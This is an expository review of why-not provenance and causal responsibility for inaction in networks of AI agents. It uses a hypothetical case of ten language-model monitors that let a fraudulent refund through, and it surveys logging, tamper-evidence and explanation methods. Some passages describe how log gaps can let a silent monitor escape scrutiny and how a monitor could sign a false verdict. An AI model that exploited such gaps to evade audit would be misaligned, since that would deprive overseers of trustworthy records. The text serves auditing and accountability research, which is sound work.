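Meta provenance extends why-not questions to the program itself by storing each part of a rule as a tuple that an investigator can ask about and change. *Automated Network Repair with Meta Provenance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with the example of a programmer who copies a rule written for switch 2 and forgets to change the number to 3, so a backup web server receives no requests. The method looks for changes that would make the missing requests arrive, starting with those that correct common programming errors, then replays recorded traffic to check whether each change disrupts anything else. *Automated Bug Removal for Software-Defined Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested a full version on five bugs. The system generated 54 candidate repairs, of which 48 solved the immediate problem, but 34 of those had significant side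 effects. The operator could choose from the remaining 14, or two or three for each bug. Generating the candidates took less than 25 seconds for each bug, and less than 50 seconds for one of the bugs in networks of up to 169 routers. For case 17, such a system could propose lowering the threshold to 0.74 as well as filling the roster, and a replay of past refunds would show how many more cases would then go to a person, though not whether the staff would have time to read them.

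## When many agents could have acted, whose inaction is the cause?

A why-not explanation can list every condition that failed and every machine that sent nothing. If ten agents could each have stopped a payment and none did, all ten belong on the list. An investigator who wants to know which ones mattered needs a way to compare them.

### A score for missing facts

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, rank causes by a number called responsibility. They start with the facts in the database and a set of candidates, which are facts that are missing but might have been present. A candidate is a counterfactual cause of an absence if adding it alone would make the missing result appear. It is an actual cause if it would have this effect once somebody had added certain other candidates that were not enough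 by themselves. The fewer other candidates this takes, the higher the score:

```
responsibility = 1 / (1 + smallest number of other changes needed)
```

A missing fact that could never have made a difference scores 0.

In the version of the refund network where a language model decides whether to flag a case, a flag is a base fact, like a roster entry. The candidate causes are the missing flag for case 17 and the missing roster entry for Ana. Escalation needs both, so adding one makes a difference only if the other is added too, and each scores 1/2.

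Now suppose ten monitors watch the payments, and an objection from any one of them stops a payment. None objects to case 17. Any single objection would have stopped it, so each of the ten missing objections scores 1. In a third arrangement, a payment stops only if three monitors all vote against it, and none of them votes. Each missing vote would have mattered only if the other two monitors had voted against the payment, so each scores 1/3.

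| Arrangement | Other changes needed | Score of each missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag and duty officer both missing | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of ten objections would do | 0 | 1 |
| Three votes required, none cast | 2 | 1/3 |

Meliou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed query made of joins and projections, finding these scores for a missing result always takes polynomial time. Finding them for a result that is present can be NP-hard. Missing results are easier because, as with repairs, a fixed query limits how many facts would have to be added.

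### What the score measures

The scores are not shares of the blame, because they need not add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1. Each of the ten silent monitors scores 1, for a total of 10, and a hundred silent monitors would total 100. If all ten had objected, each objection would score only 1/10 as a cause of the stopped payment, because it would make a difference only if the other nine were withdrawn.

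A monitor's score can also depend on what the other monitors do. In a system where any three of ten monitors can stop a payment by voting against it, each monitor scores 1/3 if none of them votes. If two vote against it, the other eight each score 1.

Votes may also have different weights. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, in *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, give an example where the values present add up to 150 and the missing candidates are 10 and 50. If the total has to reach 160, either candidate is enough, so both score 1. For 210, both are necessary, so each scores 1/2. For 220, even both together fall short, so neither is a cause. Similarly, if the monitors on the list could not have stopped a payment even together, none of them counts as a cause by this calculation.

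The score does not show which missing fact is indispensable. If the candidates include a roster entry for each of the 300 employees, each entry scores 1/2, the same as the flag, even though every repair must include the flag and any one of the entries will do.

Order can matter too, as it does for the Why-Not algorithm. When Meliou and colleagues apply their method to the steps of a workflow, only the first step that drops a row counts as a cause. In the five-step query for case 17, where the score filter comes before the join with the roster, this gives the filter 1/2 and the join 0. Treating the two conditions as simultaneous gives each 1/2.

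### The assigned monitor and the bystander

Suppose the company had assigned case 17 to monitor 4. The other nine monitors had their own cases, but any of them could also have stopped the payment. All ten missing objections score 1, because the score depends only on whether an objection would have stopped the payment.

The investigator could list monitor 4's objection as the only candidate, since Meliou and colleagues' method lets the user choose the candidates. But the investigator would then have decided whose silence could be a cause before calculating anything.

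*Responsibility and Blame*, the paper by Chockler and Halpern that introduced the score, also defines a degree of blame, which takes account of what an agent knew. It is the agent's expected responsibility across the situations it considered possible. In the paper's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

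For the monitors, the bad outcome is that a fraudulent refund is paid. Suppose monitor 4 had seen a receipt that made fraud 90% likely, while monitor 7 had seen only the amount, which made fraud 2% likely. If neither had reason to expect anyone else to object, their degrees of blame are 0.9 and 0.02. If monitor 4 had good reason to think someone else was 80% likely to stop a fraudulent payment, its degree of blame falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

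This separates monitors that had evidence from monitors that did not, but it doesn't separate the assigned monitor from a bystander who saw the same receipt. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what somebody knew than about what they should have known. Nobody can determine the latter from a log without a standard for what each agent should have known.

### Too many causes

Philosophers have a version of the same problem. In an example from Beebee (2004), Flora regularly waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and they die. It seems natural to call her failure a cause of their death, and it passes a simple counterfactual test, since the orchids would have lived if she had watered them. But the same test is passed by the failure of every other neighbour, of people on the other side of the world, and even of a cow that might have wandered in and splashed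 water on the orchids.

In *Omissions as Possibilities*, Bernstein calls this the selectivity question and lists it separately from the question of what an omission is. The question also arises in the refund network. A power cut that shut down the payment server would have stopped the payment for case 17, but nobody investigating the payment would list the absence of a power cut among its causes.

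### Explanations without causes

Beebee argues that absences are never causes. On this view, causation is a relation between events, and Flora's failure to water the orchids is not an event. It is still true that the orchids died because Flora did not water them. That statement explains the death by ruling out one possible part of its history and indicating what would have happened if she had watered them.

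By this standard, it is equally true that the orchids died because you did not water them. Beebee distinguishes true explanations from adequate ones. To somebody who wants to know whom to blame, the explanation about you is true but misleading. This view suits why-not provenance fairly well, since an investigator can accept each of the ten monitors' silence as a true explanation without calling any of them a cause. The investigator still has to choose among these explanations, because which one is adequate depends on why somebody asked.

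Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, takes the opposite view, that absences can be causes and that there are far more of them than we normally mention. For example, the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive. We rarely mention such causes because they are irrelevant to the conversation, would mislead or are already obvious. Lewis argues that it is easier to explain why we leave so many causes unmentioned than why we so often call absences causes if none of them are. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* also defends absences as causes, rejecting arguments against them based on physicalism and on the wish to assume as few kinds of thing as possible.

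But Beebee thinks most people would refuse to accept that the missing cow was as much a cause as Flora, rather than merely leave such distant causes unmentioned. She presents this as an empirical claim but cites no survey. Her own view has a similar problem, because it makes the ordinary statement about Flora false as well.

A rule that only events can be causes is also hard to apply to software. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, ask whether holding one's breath is an event or the absence of breathing. A monitor that does not object to a payment might send nothing or send a message reading "no objection". Under this rule, switching from the first design to the second could turn the monitor's inaction into a cause, even though the payment goes through in the same way.

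### Selecting causes by norms

Another answer is to count an absence as a cause only if something called for the missing action. Beebee sets out this definition before rejecting it. An absence causes an outcome if both of these conditions hold:

- The outcome would not have occurred if the absent event had occurred.
- The absence is abnormal, or it violates a moral, legal, epistemic or other norm.

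This picks out Flora, who normally waters the orchids, and omits her neighbours. It also picks out a park ranger who failed to inspect a rotten tree before it fell on some rare flowers, even if it was the ranger's first day and there was no habit to break. McGrath (2005) made a similar proposal, which *Absence and Abnormality* illustrates with a person whose plants have withered. The owner's failure to water them was a cause, because having the owner water plants is a normal way to prevent them from withering, but Jeff Bezos's failure was not, because it would be very odd for him to water them.

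Beebee agrees that the definition fits how people talk but denies that it describes causation. One of her objections is that it would make facts about what caused what depend on human rules. Those facts would also be relative to whoever is judging. If you think a drug's side effects were foreseeable and I do not, the manufacturer's failure to warn patients would be a cause for you but not for me. In some cases there would be no answer. Suppose Flora always does favours for about a month and then stops. Whether it is abnormal for her to stop watering after thirty days depends on which of her habits we compare it with.

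How easily a missing action could have happened is a poor substitute for a norm about who should have acted. Flora was more likely than anyone else to water the orchids, so her watering them would have been a smaller departure from what happened. But Beebee replies that any cutoff for how small the departure must be is arbitrary. People also blame a dog's blindness on an owner who ignored its eye infection, even if the owner had never looked after it properly. The same holds for a monitor that misses 95% of the frauds assigned to it. Its silence is statistically normal, but it would be strange to excuse the monitor for that reason, since it was still supposed to report those frauds.

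Beebee's objections matter less to an investigator than to someone who wants a theory of causation. An investigator can accept that an answer depends on a company's policy, as long as the report names the policy and readers can dispute it.

### Ranking what is normal

A third approach keeps the counterfactual test but restricts the alternatives it may consider. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom has been given responsibility for a patient called Billy. Nobody treats Billy, who stays ill. The plain test makes all 100 doctors causes. Halpern therefore ranks the possible situations by how normal they are and allows only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. With monitors in place of doctors, the ranking is:

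| Situation | Rank (higher is less normal) |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has the case and nobody objects | 0 |
| One monitor has the case and objects | 1 |
| One monitor has the case and nobody objects | 2 |
| One monitor has the case and a different one objects | 3 |

What happened in case 17 has rank 2. Monitor 4's silence is a cause because an objection from it would have had rank 1, while a bystander's silence is not, because an objection from a bystander would have had rank 3. Under the same restriction, monitor 4 has a responsibility score of 1 and the others score 0.

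The result depends entirely on the ranking, which here treats a bystander stepping in as less normal than everybody missing a fraud. If a company encouraged any monitor to object to anything, both objections would have the same rank, and all ten monitors would count as causes again.

Halpern and Hitchcock extend this idea so that causes can be better or worse. They compare candidates by the most normal situation in which changing each one would have prevented the outcome. In their example, the weather is hot, a neighbour does not water some flowers, and the flowers die. Cool weather or watering would have saved them. Halpern and Hitchcock show that four philosophical positions agree on these facts and differ only over what is normal:

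| Position | What is normal | Is the neighbour's inaction a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions are never causes | Not acting is always more normal than acting | No |
| Omissions are always causes | Watering is about as normal as cool weather | Yes, about as much as the heat |
| Omissions are secondary causes | Watering is less normal than cool weather, but no less normal than not watering | Yes, but less than the heat |
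| It depends on norms | Watering is normal if the neighbour was supposed to do it | Only if the neighbour was supposed to water |

There is some evidence that people judge causes this way. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Only assistants were allowed to take them. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where the professor was also allowed to take pens, the averages were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. Participants in these experiments judged actions, so the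 results are only indirect evidence about inaction.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the plain responsibility score also qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. The pen experiment is compatible with this finding, but suggests that the match will fail when only one candidate broke a rule. Both people took a pen and either could have prevented the shortage, so the plain score would be 1 for each.

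Halpern and Hitchcock respond to the objection that this makes causation subjective and vague. They argue that the equations describing what depends on what remain objective, and that norms matter only when people select causes after the event. They add that people can defend or criticise a ranking with reasons, as lawyers do. This seems right for an investigation, and it suggests keeping the two parts separate. The network's rules and records determine which objections would have stopped the payment, and a policy determines which of those objections somebody had a right to expect.

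### What an expectation has to contain

A why-not system therefore needs something that Y! lacks, a stated expectation of who should act, when and on what evidence. The same need arises in failure attribution for language-model agents whenever the failure is an inaction. For the monitors, the expectation could take this form:

```
expected(m, c, d) :- assigned(m, c), received(m, c, e, t),
                     warrants_stop(e), d = t + 10
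omission(m, c)    :- expected(m, c, d), ¬objected_by(m, c, d)
```

If monitor m is assigned case c and receives evidence e that warrants stopping the payment, the first rule gives it ten minutes from the time of receipt, t, to object. The second rule records an omission if no objection arrives by the deadline, d. This makes the omission a derived fact, so an investigator can trace it to the assignment, the evidence, the deadline and the missing objection.

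These rules give different answers in situations where the responsibility score is always 1:

| Position of a monitor that could have stopped the payment | Omission by this monitor? | What to ask next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had the case and received the evidence | Yes | Why did it not object? |
| It had the case, but the evidence never arrived | No | Who should have sent the evidence? |
| It saw the evidence, but another monitor had the case | No | Should it have passed the evidence on? |
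| Nobody had the case | No | Who should have assigned it? |

In the last three situations, the investigator has to look for another expectation, which may apply to a different agent or to a person. There may be none, because the company may never have made anyone responsible for assigning cases. In that case, the fault lies in the network's design, and no monitor's silence is an omission.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who agreed to water a homeowner's flowers but was known to be unreliable. They suspect that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing that neighbour. Similarly, if a company relies on a monitor it knows to be poor, the monitor's failure to act may be less of a cause, and the company may deserve some of the causal responsibility.

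### When the expectation is unclear

Companies often write vague expectations, such as "object to anything suspicious". Case 17 had a risk score of 0.74, so silence about it was an omission if "suspicious" means a score of at least 0.7, but not if it means at least 0.8. The log cannot show which reading is correct. A system could calculate the answer under both and report that the results differ, which would be more honest than choosing a threshold without telling the reader.

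Expectations can also overlap. Suppose monitors 4 and 5 both have case 17 and neither objects. If the policy requires each of them to object, there are two omissions. If it requires at least one of them to object, the pair failed, but neither broke a rule that applied to it alone. To avoid duplicates, the policy might also tell monitors not to object to a case that another monitor is already reviewing. Both could then follow that instruction and fail to object because the other was reviewing the case.

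Halpern and Hitchcock allow two situations to be incomparable when one norm favours the first and another favours the second. Under their definition, an alternative that is incomparable with what happened cannot establish a cause. So if two instructions conflict, the definition might not count any monitor's silence as a cause of the payment, unless the company has stated which instruction takes priority.

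The risk of circular reasoning is greatest when an expectation is written after the event. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we have to identify a norm before we can use it to judge causes. A norm such as "don't cause problems" fails this test, because we can't tell whether anyone broke it without first deciding what caused the problem. "Stop every payment that turns out to be fraudulent" has a related fault. Whether a monitor complied depends on something nobody knew at the time, and the rule applies equally to all ten monitors, so it doesn't help us decide whose inaction was the cause.

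A more specific rule written afterwards can still be unfair. After learning that case 17 was fraudulent, a manager could write a rule requiring an objection to any request for 12,000 with a score of 0.74. The rule would make monitor 4's silence look like a clear breach, although nobody could have followed it on the day. The system should therefore store each expectation with the date it took effect and judge an inaction by the version in force at the time of the inaction. The new rule may still be good for future cases.

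## What must an agent network record before its silence can be explained?

Suppose monitor 4 was responsible for case 17, the customer's receipt showed signs of forgery, and the payment still went through. The rules in the previous section can establish whether monitor 4's silence was an omission, but not where the alarm failed. There are six possibilities:

| Point of failure | What happened in case 17 | Record that would identify it |
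| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence never arrived | The receipt did not reach monitor 4 | An entry for sending at one end and for delivery at the other |
| Problem not recognised | Monitor 4 read the receipt and judged it genuine | A saved verdict on every case, including those where it found nothing wrong |
| No rule or permission to act | It suspected forgery but had no authority to stop a payment above 10,000 | The rules and permissions in force at the time, and the options it rejected |
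| Attempt blocked or crashed | It tried to object, but an approval check refused or the program crashed | One entry before the attempt and another for the outcome |
| Message lost | It sent an objection that never reached the payment server | A numbered message and an acknowledgement |
| Warning ignored | The payment server received the objection and paid anyway | The recipient's own entries for the arrival and for what it did next |

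As with the flag missing from Desk, these failures need different repairs, and the recipient's log alone can't distinguish most of them. A log of monitor 4's completed actions isn't much better, because it is empty unless monitor 4 sent something.

### Attempts that came to nothing

If a log contains only finished calls, a monitor that crashed while objecting looks the same as one that never tried to object. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which describes design patterns for agent systems, includes audit code that runs before and after each action, and when an action ends in an error. If monitor 4's log shows the start of an objection and nothing afterwards, the program probably stopped before the objection was finished.

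The network must also record the calls it refuses. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a program library that checks model and tool calls against budgets, policies and required confirmations before letting them run. When the library refuses a call, it saves the call's type and a digest of its contents, a short code that changes if the contents change. An investigator could therefore learn that monitor 4 tried to stop a payment and was refused. The digest would let them check a guess about what the objection said, but not read it. Pollard creates no completed entry for a call that crashes, and it has no record of calls that bypass it.

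Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents should pause when they lack information, confirmation or authority, and that the system should log every pause. Otherwise, a justified pause looks the same from outside as a crash. They want each entry to include at least these details:

- the time and the tool that the system blocked
- the condition that was not met
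- the user's message at that moment
- what the agent did instead, and how that turned out

If monitor 4 had no authority to stop large payments, such an entry would show it directly.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven language models in 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and server administration. With a check before each tool call, between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous scenarios ended in a block or pause. They suggest the rate was no higher because some agents declined on their own without calling a tool, so the check had nothing to intercept.

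This gap is serious for alarms. A monitor that accepts a forged receipt as valid never attempts to raise an alarm, so a check of its tool calls will not reveal the mistake.

### Verdicts and rejected options

The company could close this gap by requiring monitors to record "objection", "no objection" or "unable to assess" for every assigned case. A "no objection" entry that refers to the receipt would show that monitor 4 had the evidence and chose not to act. If a verdict were missing at the deadline, the investigator would look for a crash or a case that never arrived. A list of expected actions limits what must be logged, since nobody could log everything that ten monitors did not do.

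A verdict does not include the reason for it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two agents investigating a database fault make identical tool calls. One checks a component because it plans to go through every layer in order, and the other because it has noticed a clue in an error message. The paper argues that software generally has to capture such reasons while the agent works, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the saved state. The reasons an agent gives may still not be true.

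It also helps to know which options the agent rejected. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a "decision artifact", a lasting record of the options a system considered, the policies it applied and why it rejected each alternative. Chernov compared this with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time, by asking which questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

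| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option did it use? | yes | no |
| What else did it consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | yes | yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | yes | no |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again and check it? | yes | no |

The score of six against two comes from only ten decisions, all about policies for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. None involved language-model agents. Chernov also chose the questions, and an admission log was bound to fail four of them because it holds only one proposal and one verdict. In the last test, the auditor picked the top-ranked option that passed the policies and compared it with the system's choice. The two choices matched all ten times, which shows that the records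 were consistent but not that the rankings were right.

For case 17, a decision artifact could show whether monitor 4 lacked permission to object or failed to recognise the problem. If "object" appears among the rejected options with the reason "no authority above 10,000", the monitor stayed silent because it lacked permission. If "object" doesn't appear, the monitor probably never considered it. That inference requires the artifact to list every option considered, and Chernov's prototype left out some of what its own specification required, such as the context of each decision.

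### What agent provenance systems record now

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend W3C PROV, a general standard for describing provenance, to AI agents. Their software saves prompts, responses and tool calls and links them to the rest of a workflow. Their example imitates a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer of a metal part as a 3D printer builds it. They publish five example queries:

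1. Which data and steps led to a decision?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, what were the available options and what was its reasoning?
3. What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision affect later steps?
5. Where did erroneous data come from, and how did it spread?

All five start from a decision the agent made. The query about layer 2 comes closest to a why-not question because it also returns the options the agent could have chosen.

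The saved data could support other queries. If the receipt appears in none of monitor 4's prompts, the evidence probably never reached the model. If it does appear and the response labels it genuine, the model failed to recognise the forgery. A missing printer decision is easier to spot than a missing alarm, because the printer's agent makes one decision for each layer, while alarms follow no such schedule. A missing decision for layer 7 would leave a gap between layers 6 and 8.

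*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds provenance graphs from ordinary logs after a run has finished. One view counts how often each run used each tool. If that view listed a tool for stopping payments, a count of zero would show that monitor 4 never called it, but not why.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) takes three kinds of provenance from database research: where a value came from, why a result exists and how a system produced it. The paper uses provenance to check whether an agent's proposed action has a basis in its instructions and data. Why-not provenance is not among the three, and the check does not apply to a silent agent because it proposes no action.

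Two searches of arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found no system that answers why-not questions over the provenance of language-model agents. The nearest match was *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents whose goals and plans are explicit. Such a system may exist elsewhere, for example in a commercial product.

### How completeness measures treat inaction

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how complete a record is. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions, such as tool calls and approvals, that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required details that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. For example, a log that includes a database call but omits the query has good coverage and poor fidelity.

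Neither measure counts inaction. If monitor 4 made 50 tool calls and all of them are in the log, its coverage is 100%, even if it should have made a 51st call to stop the payment.

Nian and colleagues give only indirect evidence about how existing projects would score. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, and they argue that systems with such weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

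They also propose measuring how many phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers, appear in the record. They acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They treat this as an open problem, though explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

Reconstructing events from agents' text doesn't explain an agent's silence either, because a silent agent leaves no text to attribute. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents write, so that an auditor without logs can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

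### Could a person have intervened?

When a warning goes to a person, the record has to show that it arrived and whether somebody had the authority and enough time to act on it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a plain log of actions cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene.

Suppose monitor 4's objection appeared on Ana's screen ten seconds before the payment became irreversible. A log of only those two times would suggest that Ana ignored the warning, even if she lacked permission to cancel payments or had too little time to read the objection and respond. The network would need to save Ana's permissions at that moment, the time the warning became visible and the last moment when cancelling would have worked.

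Janssen's argument is so far purely conceptual. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of information, from a plain log to a full record. Janssen says the argument would be false or trivial in that setting if the panel with the plain log did as well as the one with the full record.

### When a missing entry is evidence

The closed-world assumption is that if an event has no log entry, it did not happen. This is safe only if the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires an approval to be recorded on a separate server before any email with an attachment goes out. Zhao allows three verdicts on the firm's claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable.

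For one email, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the email contradicts the claim. For another, the log also shows no approval, but the firm lost an hour of the log while moving its storage, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

The omission rule from the previous section needs the same distinction:

```
omission(m, c)  :- expected(m, c, d), ¬objected_by(m, c, d), complete(d)
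undecided(m, c) :- expected(m, c, d), ¬objected_by(m, c, d), ¬complete(d)
```

Here complete(d) means that evidence shows the log of objections has no gaps in the ten minutes before the deadline, d. Without this condition, a lost objection would count as an omission by monitor 4.

A gap in the record can also hide an omission. The rules derive an expected objection for monitor 4 only if the record shows that it received the evidence. If a storage fault erased that entry from the delivery log, the rules would derive no expected objection and therefore no omission, and monitor 4 would escape scrutiny. So the investigator has to check that every log the rules use is complete, not just the log of objections.

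An agent's log alone cannot provide evidence that it is complete, because it doesn't show events the agent never recorded. Zhao therefore requires a comparison with a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that handles every email. The refund company could compare monitor 4's verdicts with the list of cases assigned to it. If the list has 200 cases but monitor 4 gave 197 verdicts, three are missing. No outside record would show what monitor 4 failed to notice in the 197 cases it did judge.

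As Zhao points out, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Making gaps visible

Several techniques make it safer to draw conclusions from a missing entry, though each covers only some of the ways a record can be incomplete:

| Technique | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
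| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence numbers | An entry missing from the middle of a log | Entries missing from the end, and events that never got a number |
| Heartbeats, which are regular signals that a program is running | Periods when the program or its connection was down | Whether the program looked at the case |
| Acknowledgements | A message with no confirmed delivery | Whether the recipient acted on it |
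| Marked gaps | Periods or items for which records are unavailable | What happened there |
| Tamper-evident logs | Changes to entries after the event | False entries, and events that nobody recorded |

Pollard uses two of these ideas. While a call is running, it regularly renews a time-limited reservation, much like a heartbeat, and records if the reservation lapses. It can also seal a finished record with a chain of digests, each computed partly from the one before. The seal reveals missing or reordered entries if someone keeps the final digest outside the system. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, includes a completeness check that identifies the evidence missing from an explanation.

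Zhou, Fei and colleagues, in *Secure Network Provenance*, combine most of these techniques in a system called SNooPy, which assumes that an attacker may control any of the machines. An objection would travel through it like this:

1. Monitor 4 adds the objection to its log and sends it with a signed hash, which is a kind of digest. Each hash depends on the previous one, so the signature commits monitor 4 to everything in its log up to that point.
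2. The payment server checks the signature, logs the arrival and returns a signed acknowledgement.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, monitor 4 alerts the person who maintains the system.

If monitor 4 later deletes or rewrites an entry, its log no longer matches the signed hashes held by other machines. An unacknowledged message on its own could mean a problem with the sender, the recipient or the connection. The alert in the third step makes it possible to assign a fault, because if the log contains an unacknowledged message and the maintainer never received an alert, the sender must be faulty.

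Like Y!, SNooPy marks the gaps in an explanation. Parts that depend on a machine's log stay yellow until the machine provides the log.

Zhou and colleagues say SNooPy can't explain why something is absent. A machine can also lie about its local inputs. Monitor 4 could sign an entry stating that it found the receipt genuine, and the signature would prove only that monitor 4 wrote it.

SNooPy also assumes that machines behave deterministically, except under what Zhou and colleagues call "maybe" rules. Such a rule specifies which inputs allow a machine to produce an output, but doesn't require the machine to produce it. A "maybe" rule could describe a language model that decides whether to object. But the rule always allows silence, so SNooPy would never treat monitor 4's failure to object as a fault.

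These protections seem to be rare in agent systems. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compared had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent provenance, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not establish such guarantees.

### Volume and privacy

Checking tool calls and signing records of them need not slow agents down much. Aegis, a system described by Nian and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed entry to a chained log. In their test of 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

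SNooPy adds 365 bytes for each message to cover a timestamp, signature data and an acknowledgement, so traffic grows proportionally more when messages are short. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, traffic rose about sixteenfold for Internet routing software, whose messages averaged 68 bytes, partly because their version also sent more messages. Traffic rose by 0.2% for a data-processing system with messages of about a megabyte. The routing machines produced the most log data, about 7.3 gigabytes per machine each week.

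For language-model agents, the evidence would probably take up most of the space. Suppose each of the ten monitors reads 80 kilobytes of text about every case, and the company handles 10,000 cases a day. Saving all of that text would take 8 gigabytes a day, and SNooPy's extra data would add less than 0.5%. If all ten monitors read the same text, the company could store it once and have each monitor's entry refer to it by its hash, reducing the total to about 0.8 gigabytes a day.

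Privacy is harder to protect, because these records contain customers' names, purchases and messages. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends making records tamper-evident enough for an audit but small enough to protect privacy, and setting access and retention by role. For example, a developer might see detailed errors, while customers would see only the actions that involved them, the stated reasons and how to seek a remedy. SNooPy assumes that the investigator may see everything, which is reasonable within one company but unlikely to be true across several.

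The company could keep only hashes in the tamper-evident log and store the text separately. It could then delete a customer's receipt at the end of the retention period without breaking the chain. After that, an investigator could still establish that monitor 4 received a document and returned "no objection", but not whether the document showed signs of forgery that monitor 4 should have recognised.

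## Can an agent's plan, its stated reasons or its transcript say why it did not act?

Suppose the records show that the forged receipt reached monitor 4, which did not object. The investigator still has to find out why. How much the agent can help explain this depends on how it makes decisions, and the explanation is easiest to get from an agent that chooses its actions from a written plan.

### Agents with explicit goals and plans

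A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent works through a tree of goals. Some goals require every branch below them, others require the agent to choose one, and a branch may have a condition. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes an agent that wants coffee. It can get coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, from Ann's office if Ann is in, or from a shop if it has money.

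If the agent fetches its own card, the full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts: one goal, three beliefs (including that Ann is out) and two preferences. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one.

To answer the second question, the method finds the point in the tree where the path to the chosen action separates from the path to the alternative. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, because they apply equally to both, and keeps the conditions and preferences that settled the choice. In a test on 1,000 random trees, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

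A monitor built this way might have two options for each case, "clear" and "object". If asked why it cleared case 17 instead of objecting, it could report that it had no authority to stop the payment, or that it could have objected but preferred to clear. If objecting required a belief that the receipt was forged, it could report that it lacked this belief, but the tree would not show why the belief was missing.

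The method explains why an agent did X rather than something else, so it needs an action to start from. It does not apply if monitor 4 crashed or never opened the case.

A user study of the method analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, with mixed results. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

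The choice of alternative may explain part of this. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip and didn't explain why the robot flipped it at all.

### Policies learned by trial and error

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such tree. They learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain a team's inaction by comparing situations. They run the trained team many times and describe each situation by yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot detects an obstacle. To explain why two robots don't remove an obstacle, the method then takes three steps:

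1. It records the features of the situation in the question.
2. It collects the situations in which the robots do remove the obstacle.
3. It uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas, to find a minimal condition that separates the first from the second.

In one example, the explanation is that neither robot has detected the obstacle. It must mention both because removing an obstacle takes two ground robots. A filter based on knowledge of the task leaves out irrelevant features, such as whether there is a fire nearby. The filter also makes the method practical. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered version answered a why-not question in 57 milliseconds, while the unfiltered version had not finished after an hour.

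Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 116 people, who used them to predict what the robots would do. Participants answered an average of 5.2 of six questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. The questions covered when robots act and what they do, as well as why they don't act.

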